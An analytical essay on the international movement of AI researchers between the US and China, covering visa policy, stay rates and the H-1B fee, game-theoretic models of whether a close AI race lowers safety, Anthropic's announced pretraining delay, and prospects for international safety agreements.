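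After graduating, a foreign student can work for a year under a scheme called Optional Practical Training, and science and engineering graduates can add two more years. Chinese nationals made up nearly a quarter of the people on the longer version in 2023, according to the Quincy Institute. Most graduates who want to stay need an H-1B, the main work visa for people with degrees, and the extra years give employers more chances to enter them in the lottery held each spring for a limited number of visas. In the 2025 draw the government selected about 120,000 of 344,000 eligible entries, or 35 per cent. At those odds a graduate who can enter three times has a 73 per cent chance of being picked at least once, so ending the two extra years would halve the chance of staying by this route. The government now weights the draw towards better-paid jobs, which should help anyone with an offer from a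 large AI company. An administration can change Optional Practical Training by regulation, without Congress, and the Department of Homeland Security put a revision on its agenda in 2025.

A visa is also of little use to a doctoral student without funding. Research grants pay for many doctoral students in technical subjects, both foreign and American. For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress cut it by about 3 per cent. The foundation had already reduced its new graduate fellowships from about 2,000 in 2024 to 1,500 in 2025. Only citizens and permanent residents can hold these fellowships, so the reduction affected only domestic students.

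### The $100,000 fee

The most publicised rule probably matters less to frontier laboratories than any of these. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions, but by early October 2026 the government could not collect the fee because of court rulings. Leo Sorokin, a Massachusetts judge, threw out the policy in June in a case brought by 20 states. He held that a president may limit entry to the country but not by imposing a tax (Bloomberg Government, *Congress’ Taxing Power Key to Trump Loss on $100,000 H-1B Fee*). An appeals court refused in July to suspend his ruling. Trump still extended the fee in September, to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). On 30 September a second judge, in California, barred agencies from enforcing the original fee or the extension because they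 had skipped the required public consultation (IANS, *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee*, 2026).

A court in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, and the National Law Review lists that case as under appeal. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the Department of Homeland Security still intends to collect the fee if the Massachusetts order is overturned, so employers who hire abroad in the meantime may risk owing it later.

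The fee never applied to people already in the United States who were changing from one visa to another, according to Gulf News' *US updates $100,000 H-1B fee*. A company could therefore hire a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Berkeley without paying it, but would owe $100,000 for an equally good student in Toronto. Over the three years of a first H-1B visa, the fee comes to about $33,000 a year. That is a small amount for a company that can pay signing bonuses like Meta's, but it is roughly half the salary of a postdoctoral researcher at a university. Bloomberg Government reports that the fee effectively stopped H-1B hiring at universities, hospitals and schools. The immigration-services company Alma cites court filings in which the government said that fewer than 100 employers had paid it.

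The $100,000 H-1B visa fee may even have helped AI companies a little. Registrations by large IT outsourcing firms reportedly fell by 92 per cent (PTI's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026)). New visas are capped at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, so each remaining registration had a better chance of being selected.

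H-1B visas are a poor proxy for AI talent. IANS reports that about 71 per cent of the petitions approved in the 2024 fiscal year were for people born in India and 12 per cent for people born in China. By contrast, about 35 per cent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions took their first degree in China. The Carnegie sample, scaled up to the whole 2025 conference, implies about 8,800 authors working in America, roughly a tenth of one year's quota of new H-1B visas. A government could admit every plausible frontier researcher through a separate route too small to affect the wider argument about immigration and wages. The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", already provides part of that route. It has no annual limit and no lottery, though a student with one good paper may struggle to qualify.

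### Who stays and who leaves

The five-year stay rate of Chinese nationals with American science and engineering doctorates has fallen from over 90 per cent to about 83 per cent for those who graduated between 2017 and 2019. The Quincy Institute gives a range of 85 to 95 per cent for graduates from the early 2000s to the late 2010s, so the latest figure is just below that range. If Chinese nationals earn around 6,000 of these doctorates a year, a fall from 90 to 83 per cent means the United States loses about 420 more scientists and engineers from each year's graduates, most of them outside AI.

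The stay rate is slow to show the effects of policy changes. Most of the 2017–19 graduates began their doctorates before the China Initiative started in 2018. The five-year stay rate for 2025 graduates will not be available until 2030.

More recent evidence consists mostly of individual cases. More than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for China in the first eight months of 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). One was Chen Ye, a semiconductor specialist with nearly two decades in the industry, who joined Zhejiang University. These cases can't establish a departure rate without a count of similar scientists who stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang had that count for AI and found that 87 of 100 leading researchers had stayed through 2025.

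Between 2003 and 2022, Chinese scientists in America whose work ranked in the top half by citations became about three percentage points more likely to return to China relative to those in the bottom half, according to SCCEI. Chemistry accounts for almost all of the shift, and the data don't cover computer science. If the pattern in AI resembles chemistry's, a steady overall stay rate could hide a growing loss of highly cited researchers.

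Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that she worries most about tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. Models still do this part of AI research badly, so a departing researcher may take away what American laboratories can least easily replace with compute. Several American proposals would make such departures more likely. One would treat some foreign workers as removable as soon as they lose the job tied to their visa, instead of after a grace period (de Guzman, *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*, 2026). Another would end the practice of normally renewing a visa when the facts haven't changed (IANS, *US moves to end H-1B extension 'deference'*, 2026). Both were still proposals in October 2026. They would affect people who already know how American laboratories work, and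 a researcher who had to leave within days of a lay-off would be easy for a Chinese company to recruit.

### The case for openness

About two thirds of the leading AI researchers in America earned their first degree abroad, so broad immigration restrictions affect the country's main source of talent. But these restrictions apply to new arrivals and leave most current researchers in place, so the damage depends on how quickly new researchers replace them.

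The AI research workforce changes quickly. The number of NeurIPS authors working in America probably rose by about 46 per cent between 2022 and 2025, even as the American share fell, because the conference almost doubled in size. If the usual proportion of the additional authors were foreign-trained, a complete halt to arrivals in 2022 would have cut the American total in 2025 by at least a fifth, and by more if some of the 2022 authors had since left research. No government has proposed a complete halt, but by the same calculation, a restriction that stopped a tenth of arrivals would have reduced the total by about 2 per cent over three years, too little to show up in a ranking of countries.

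Americans could not quickly replace foreign doctoral students. Foreign students earned nearly 44 per cent of American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2023, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* To replace them all, almost 80 per cent more Americans would have to complete doctorates in these fields.

The United States' lead in compute strengthens the case for admitting foreign researchers. With the Cobb–Douglas formula and equal weights, one more researcher adds output in proportion to the square root of the compute available per researcher. The United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China and slightly fewer leading researchers, so an extra researcher would add about three times as much in the United States as in China. The ratio is even higher if compute and researchers are strong complements.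 The United States therefore gains more from each researcher who moves there from China than China loses.

Soviet mathematicians pushed out many of their American colleagues in the 1990s, so some supporters of openness go too far in claiming that foreign students never compete with Americans. The Quincy Institute's statement that Chinese students "have not displaced US workers" is also too strong as a general rule. It is more likely to hold at AI companies, which have been hiring quickly, than in university departments that are losing grants.

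### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that American universities train people who later work for a rival, and that some foreign staff pass on secrets. Both have happened. Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, has an American doctorate. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI hardware and software. He had copied confidential files while setting up a company in China.

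Known espionage cases are rare compared with the number of people a nationality rule would affect. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 prosecutions under the China Initiative, of which 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The Quincy Institute puts the number of college-educated workers of Chinese origin in America at more than 750,000, so there was about one Economic Espionage Act case for every 40,000 workers. Many thefts must go undetected. But even if there were a hundred times as many cases as prosecutors charged, about one worker in 400 would be involved, and a ban would exclude hundreds of honest people for each thief.

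The number of thieves is a poor measure of the harm, however, because one employee who copied a frontier model's weights could give a rival more than a thousand returning students would. That is a good argument for strict security inside laboratories, such as limiting who can reach the weights and recording every copy. It is a weaker argument for Proclamation 10043, which screens people by their previous university several years before they could have access to anything secret. Google hired Ding in 2019, so a ban on new students that began in 2020 would not have stopped him.

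Visa rules also don't stop Chinese laboratories from learning through published papers or distillation. The Quincy Institute accepts that theft and undisclosed foreign funding are problems, and recommends tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive fields and openness elsewhere. That compromise is hard to apply to frontier AI, because students learn much the same methods for harmless projects as for dangerous ones.

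### Whether refusing entry slows China

Students whom the United States refuses can still become researchers elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 Chinese students want American doctorates. If the United States admits them all and 83 per cent stay, it gains 830 researchers, and 170 return to China with American training. If it refuses them all, some go to Britain, Canada or Australia, as the rise in Chinese students in other English-speaking countries after 2016 suggests. Suppose 300 do so and never return, while the other 700 do research in China.

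China is then worse off only if an American-trained returnee is worth more than about four home-trained researchers (700/170 ≈ 4.1). The United States improves its position relative to China only if a returnee is worth more than about nine, because the United States loses 830 researchers and China gains 700, a combined shift of 1,530, while China loses 170 returnees. If no students go to third countries, the thresholds rise to about six and eleven.

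A supporter of restriction could object that Chinese universities and companies might not have room for everyone. If half of the 700 never became researchers, the thresholds would fall to about two and seven. Refusal would also make much more sense if most graduates went home. At a stay rate of 50 per cent, with 700 still going into Chinese research, the United States would come out ahead by refusing admission if a returnee were worth more than 2.4 home-trained researchers. For the same reason, refusal makes more sense for courses such as one-year master's degrees, whose graduates probably leave more often than people with doctorates.

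Little evidence suggests that American training makes a researcher nine times as valuable to China. DeepSeek's core team on R1 apparently had no foreign degrees, and returning life scientists fell behind similar colleagues who stayed in America. A founder like Yang may be worth hundreds of ordinary researchers, but Yang already had a degree from Tsinghua and might have started a company without his American doctorate.

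China's research has also grown without reducing America's. SCCEI reports that in leading natural science journals, the share of citations going to Chinese scientists working in China rose from about 2 per cent to 25 per cent between 2003 and 2022, while the share going to those in America stayed about the same. China achieved that growth largely by educating more people at home and keeping them there, and turning Chinese scientists away from America would add to it.

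### China's search for foreigners

The Chinese government is trying to attract foreigners as well as bring back its own citizens. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. Holders can take part in research exchanges and start businesses, but it was unclear from the announcement whether they could take ordinary jobs. Many Chinese social media users objected to bringing in foreign graduates when youth unemployment was nearly 20%. The main national science foundation also offers young researchers who move from abroad 1 to 3 million yuan (about $140,000 to $420,000) for their projects, although most recipients are Chinese.

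The Straits Times reports that these efforts have brought in few foreign AI researchers. The 2025 NeurIPS count isn't a fair test of the K visa, which was only two months old at the time, but it does show how low the starting point was. Only one or two of every 41 authors working in China had a first degree from elsewhere. Tripling that number would gain China about three authors in every 100 worldwide, the same gain as raising its retention rate from 69 to 74 per cent. Retention rose by 12 points in the previous three years, so persuading Chinese graduates to stay is a much more promising policy than recruiting foreigners.

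Pay is one obstacle. Lee told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley companies often pay two or three times as much as large Chinese ones. She also described bureaucratic and political constraints on academic life. Most foreigners would have to work in Chinese too, a difficulty that returning citizens don't face.

### How long education takes

Education policies work slowly because each stage of training has to follow the one before. The times below assume a four-year first degree and a doctorate of five or six years.

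| Policy | First research | First full-time laboratory job after a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Admit an established researcher from abroad | Within a year | Within a year |
| Admit a foreign doctoral student | One to two years | Five to six years |
| Fund another doctoral place for a home graduate | One to two years | Five to six years |
| Add a university place for a school leaver | Five to six years | Nine to ten years |
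| Improve mathematics teaching for 12-year-olds | About 12 years | 15 to 16 years |

Some people join a laboratory straight after a first degree, which shortens the times in the last two rows by five or six years. Admitting a foreign doctoral student is no faster than funding a domestic one if a good domestic applicant exists. Immigration saves time because immigrants have already finished school and a first degree at another country's expense.

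China's university expansion took even longer to reach the top of the field. The government began rapidly increasing university places in 1999. China passed the United States in annual doctorates eight years later, but in NeurIPS authors only after 2022. If the United States began a similar expansion in 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would see the result in NeurIPS authorship around 2050.

Nobody knows what human researchers will contribute to AI by the time today's pupils are old enough to join them, since models already design some experiments more efficiently than experts. A government can still have good reasons to teach more mathematics, because engineers and nurses need it whatever happens in AI, but it should not expect this to change which countries lead in AI in the next few years. Short AI courses will have even less effect. Since autumn 2025, schools in Beijing have had to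 teach at least eight hours of AI a year, which may help pupils use the technology but will not by itself produce researchers.

The quickest education policy is to fund people who have already shown talent, starting with olympiad medallists from poorer countries who can't afford an American university. At $80,000 a year, full four-year scholarships for 100 medallists would cost $32 million for each year's intake, less than a third of the largest signing bonus that Meta reportedly offered to one researcher. Most of the 100 would probably not go into AI, but those who did could join a laboratory in four years, about a decade before today's 12-year-olds could finish a doctorate.

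## Talent counts in the US–China race story, and whether parity makes a race less safe

A headline about talent can change what politicians and companies want within days, although school reforms take decades to affect who builds AI models. If readers conclude that China is about to catch up, some will want American laboratories to go faster, and laboratories in a hurry may take less care. Each step of that argument needs its own evidence. Economists and political scientists have mathematically modeled the last step, the claim that a closer race is more dangerous.

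### Opposite headlines from the same researchers

The Information headlined its report on the 2026 Carnegie count "China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent", and Stan wrote that China had overtaken the United States. Both used the share of NeurIPS authors who work in each country. In their summary for the Carnegie Endowment, Ma and Yang also call the United States a magnet for the world's AI talent, especially Chinese talent. They based this on two measures of movement, the country's net gain of researchers from abroad and the growing share of its researchers who took a first degree in China.

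Both descriptions are accurate and Stan's article gives both, but a headline can fit only one. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) used a third measure, the share of Chinese researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up who had stayed in America.

The Chinese portal 凤凰网 emphasised where people studied, reporting The Economist's finding that nine of the ten universities that educated the most 2025 authors are Chinese, with Tsinghua supplying 4 per cent of authors and MIT 1 per cent. The portal concluded that China's great strength is its ability to train people. But its article was about a Washington Post essay in which Ma used the same figures to argue that the United States should lift its limits on Chinese graduate students, because American progress at the frontier depends heavily on them.

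### From a headcount to a reason to hurry

Ma and Yang argue that elite researchers drive progress in AI, so the contest between American and Chinese models is essentially a contest for talent. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) makes the point in its title. The obvious objection is that America leads in compute.

The race story also claims that the winner will gain lasting power. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. The paper is about China's use of open models in industry and doesn't rely on researcher counts. In their follow-up for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Sheehan and Zhuang connect talent to the race by asking whether the United States is training people who will build its main rival's AI. Their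 answer was mostly no, because few had left the country.

The last step in the argument is to conclude that the leader must not slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also argues for slowing down enough to develop AI safely, and for working with China on safety while keeping export controls.

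None of these authors makes the whole argument. Together, the steps make a stronger case for haste than any of them offers, but the talent counts support only the first step. The counts are also poor evidence of what China is trying to do, because they include researchers whose work has little bearing on the most powerful systems.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest formal argument that parity is dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which combines its talent, money and other resources, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's position in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The team in front builds the system, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

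A team gets 1 if it builds a system that works, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its best way to overtake is to go just below that level, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader's system works with probability s and is worth 1 − e to the follower, so the follower's payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower holds back when

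(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants its system to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower from overtaking. That level is s = min(1, Δ/e), which matches Armstrong and colleagues' result.

With enmity at 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.4 can keep its safety level at 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. The follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.1 to overtake, for a payoff of 0.1, and it gets the same payoff (0.2 × 0.5) by holding back. If the lead is only 0.1, the highest safety level the leader can keep on these terms is 0.125.

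| Lead Δ | Leader's safety, e = 0.8 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.8 | Leader's safety, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Nobody has measured Δ or e for any real laboratory, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is still useful because it shows that halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

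Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same formula as a special case of a more general model. They also derive the follower's safety level, which is (1 − e) times the leader's, or 0.1 in the example with the larger lead. The two teams are then exactly tied, so the leader would lose if it became any more careful.

### Whose lead counts

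The formula includes only the follower's enmity. The leader's own fear of losing does not appear in it, because the leader prefers to win at its higher safety level even if it has little enmity toward the follower. Applied to the United States and China, this means that American fear of a Chinese victory would not by itself force American laboratories to take risks while they lead. It would do so if it made the Chinese side more hostile, or if Chinese laboratories took the lead.

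Companies in the same country also compete with each other. In the model, the leader has to watch the team in second place, and in late 2026 that was OpenAI, which is American like the leader, Anthropic. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation works separately for each rival, so a leader facing several must keep its safety level within the lowest of the limits they set. Suppose OpenAI trails Anthropic by 0.1 and has an enmity of 0.2. Anthropic's safety level can then be at most 0.5. If a Chinese laboratory trails by 0.3 and has an enmity of 0.8, the limit falls to 0.375, so the Chinese laboratory would determine how careful Anthropic could be, although it is further behind. If its enmity were 0.4 instead, OpenAI would set the limit, and a small Chinese gain would make no difference.

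More competitors make the race more dangerous on average, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 and enmity is 0.8, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for known capabilities gives an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five. Merging two American laboratories could therefore reduce the risk even if the talent balance with China stayed the same.

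### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes a direct trade between speed and safety, in which moving from no safety to complete safety always reduces capability by one unit. If it reduces capability by k units instead, the leader's safety level becomes Δ/(ke), so halving k has the same effect as doubling the lead Δ. In terms of time, if a leader is L months ahead and complete safety would delay it by T months, its safety level is L/(Te), up to a maximum of 1.

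If T is 24 months and enmity is 0.8, the best Chinese models' lag of three to ten months would allow a safety level between 0.16 and 0.52. If T is five years, the range falls to between 0.06 and 0.21. The safety level depends as much on T as on the lead, and a talent count gives no information about T.

Safety work might also make a company faster. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract good researchers. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of a particular practice. He adds that rivals became more interested in the practice when candidates cited it as their reason for rejecting offers. If he is right, competition for talent pushes laboratories towards safety. He is not a neutral source, and nobody has published figures on why researchers choose one laboratory over another. Still, the claim is plausible in a field where a few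 hundred people have many offers.

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. In practice a Chinese company will probably release its model a few months after an American one, and both could cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. Each team then has less reason to be careful, because its precautions hold back only itself, while its rival shares the benefit. When neither team knows its own capability, enmity is 0.8 and the weights are equal, their formula gives a safety level 40 per cent lower than when only the winner's precautions count.

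Winning may also depend partly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a number to represent how decisive a small advantage is. When it is 1, a team that is 0.1 ahead in position wins 52 per cent of the time. At 6 the team wins 65 per cent of the time, and at 50 it almost always wins. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly improves a team's chance of winning. Today's race doesn't look very decisive, since the strongest public model changes every few months and the companies that lose first place keep competing. It would become more decisive if AI systems sped up AI research so much that a lead of a few weeks grew into one that no rival could close.

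The follower holds back partly because it would also suffer from a disaster it caused. If it thought disaster impossible, it would overtake whenever it could. The leader could then keep its safety level no higher than its lead, Δ, because at that level the follower could not overtake even by giving up all its precautions. The follower's disbelief lowers the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, and from 0.5 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.2 and a lead of 0.1. A shared belief in the danger therefore matters most between rivals who are not very hostile.

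In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster discourages racing because it lowers e, which measures how bad a rival's victory is relative to a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, by contrast, that players may keep racing however large the catastrophe, in a model where coming second is harmful. One explanation is that a player who expects its rival to go ahead anyway will face the shared disaster whether or not it waits.

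Laboratories keep their best models private, so rivals have to guess how capable they are. If each team knows only its own capability, the two-team formula in *Racing to the Precipice* sets a team's safety level at its capability divided by 1 + e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0.8, a leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5 regardless of its rival's capability. If capabilities were public, it would choose 0.125 against a rival at 0.8 and 0.75 against a rival at 0.3. In this model, secrecy therefore makes a close race safer and an uneven race more dangerous.

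Whether secrecy makes a race safer on average depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, with an enmity of 0.9 and a wide spread of capabilities, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. More recently, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

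### What happens when a leader misjudges its rival

Headlines about talent could affect safety by changing how large laboratories and governments believe the gap to be. Suppose the true lead is 0.4, but the leader reads that its rival has overtaken it in talent and concludes that the lead is only 0.1. With enmity at 0.8, the leader would cut its safety level from 0.5 to 0.125, raising the chance of disaster from 50 to 87.5 per cent even though the true lead had not changed.

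Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar mistake in the Cold War. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Albert Einstein similarly regretted supporting the atomic bomb, saying he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

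Accurate news can start a race too. In an example from the same article, the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed Americans that a rival was close, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. So publishing better talent figures would correct exaggerated fears, but it would not always calm a race between countries that were evenly matched.

### When a level race is safer

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled two states that can either use a new technology now or wait until they understand its risks. In their model, whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so parity adds danger, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if the rivals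 are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will gamble on an unsafe version because it has little other chance of winning. Catching up then makes it more careful, and the shared risk falls.

This differs from the earlier result because Stafford and colleagues' model plays out over time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, and the leader can always reduce its precautions enough to stay ahead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is level with its rival has a good chance of winning later without taking risks, so it loses less by waiting. China fits the description of a capable laggard fairly well, since it is months behind and has many excellent researchers. Researcher counts don't measure whether its laboratories are hostile enough to gamble.

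Stafford and colleagues also warn that safety research can backfire. If rivals are avoiding the riskiest version of a technology, making it somewhat safer may persuade them to use it, and the extra use can cancel out the improvement. In Stafford and Trager's *IAEA Solution* (2022), rivals competing for a large prize can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Together, the models support no general rule that parity is dangerous or that a lead is safe.

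### The case against race language

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It can make cutting corners look necessary and cooperation look naive, and it can provoke the other side into a real race. At the time, companies were already competing for a small pool of skilled researchers, and China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead, and thought that researchers should argue for this.

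Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) applies the criticism to the claim that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that there is little evidence that China's government is in that race, and that acting on the claim could make it true.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extended the Armstrong model but mostly wrote "competition" instead of "race", citing Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning. Under the proposed clause, companies would agree in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. This would make losing less painful, which could reduce the pressure on rivals without changing who is ahead. If companies pledged half the prize to causes they liked fairly well (a donation being 20 per cent as bad as a disaster), an enmity of 0.8 would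 fall to about 0.44. A leader ahead by 0.1 could then choose a safety level of 0.225 instead of 0.125. States are less likely to sign such a pledge, since they want security more than profit.

Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going faster whatever the other does, even though both would be safer going slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the philosophical case against racing, arguing that it increases the danger, makes the rival more likely to race, and may bring smaller rewards than supporters think. If the rival's pace depends on one's own, restraint by one side can lead the other to slow down, and the dilemma's main assumption fails.

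In his brief for the Quincy Institute, Denis Simon sees a competition between systems for developing talent rather than a zero-sum contest for individual scientists. He argues that the zero-sum view has already narrowed American openness.

The critics' case is weakest on measurement, because nobody has shown how much race language changed any laboratory's precautions. The pressure to move fast would also remain if everyone stopped using the word "race". RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the competition and concluded that incentives would keep favouring speed until rivals had ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Language still matters, but more narrowly, because talk that persuades each side that the other is reckless makes that common knowledge harder to reach.

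### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

Other writers agree that a close race is dangerous and conclude that the United States should stay well ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that having a two-year lead rather than a two-month lead could be decisive, because a country only two months ahead has no time to spare for safety. The Armstrong model supports his argument. If complete safety takes 24 months and enmity is 0.8, a two-month lead allows a safety level of about 0.1, and a two-year lead allows complete safety.

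The argument is weaker when gaining a lead also increases hostility. Suppose tighter restrictions on chips and students double America's lead from 0.1 to 0.2, but also raise Chinese enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The safety level stays at 0.25, so the restrictions create no more room for caution. If enmity less than doubles, the larger lead improves safety. Supporters of restrictions therefore need to show how China responds as well as that the gap widens.

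A leader also has to use its lead well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a leader that slows down alone. One policy limits the speed of development to keep risk under a ceiling, and another makes researchers use AI models from some months earlier. Ignoring the follower, these policies reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent respectively. With a follower still racing, and under one assumption about how the race ends, they raise the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 97 and 87 per cent. The follower catches up while the leader waits, so there can be two dangerous frontier systems instead of one. The exact figures depend on uncertain inputs, but they show why using up a lead to slow down is worthwhile only up to a point unless the follower slows down too.

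### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. His essay was a sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

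Six weeks of calendar time is between a ninth and a quarter of that lead over China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay used up much less of the lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, at most about 2 per cent of the lead. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the delayed model can benefit from what the researchers discover. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

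A less noticed commitment may cause a longer delay. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislation to require would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Delays that long would use up a large part of a six-month lead if China did nothing similar.

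Lifland and Amodei differ mainly over how much time safety needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he gives international cooperation a minor role in his essay. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the offer was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would restart research but go as slowly as possible without losing. In the race model's terms, Lifland thinks T is so large that no realistic lead in talent or chips would be long enough.

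The simple model does not predict that a company a few months ahead of its nearest rivals would slow down voluntarily. One explanation for Anthropic's delay is that it sacrificed little, as Lifland's estimate suggests. Another is that caution helps Anthropic to hire, as Amodei claims. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This is a more direct way to use an advantage in talent, and it wouldn't show up in a national count because the researchers stay in the same country. Rivals' behaviour in early 2027 will help to separate the explanations. If OpenAI and Google adopt similar delays, Amodei's account of companies copying good practice will look stronger. If they use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, and its next delay is shorter, the evidence will favour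 the race model.

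## What movement of researchers means for international safety agreements

Anthropic could delay its next model on its own, but a slowdown lasting years would need the agreement of China, which now has enough researchers to carry on alone. Some people think this spread of talent makes an agreement necessary, because no country can monopolize the field, while others think it makes any agreement unworkable, because somebody will always be able to break it.

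### Necessary or unworkable

The argument that international safety agreements are necessary has three premises. Several countries have people who can build models near the frontier, and nobody can take that skill away from them. If one country stops building frontier models, another soon overtakes it. A catastrophic AI system would harm everyone, whoever built it. A government that accepts all three can't protect its citizens by stopping alone, so it has to persuade the others to stop too.

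DeepSeek's largely home-trained team is good evidence for the first premise. On the second, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries halted with no enforcement elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years. But the second premise also depends on chips, not only people. If the United States could deny China enough chips, it could slow down without asking for anything in return. Some people also reject the third premise, because they fear a rival government with powerful AI more than the AI itself.

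Those who think an agreement is unworkable also start from the number of able people in many countries. They add that no inspector can watch them all and that one successful cheat would ruin the agreement. Suppose 50,000 people could contribute to frontier research, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of joining a secret project in a given year. On average, five would join each year, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1 per cent, so an agreement that collapses at the first violation would probably not last a year.

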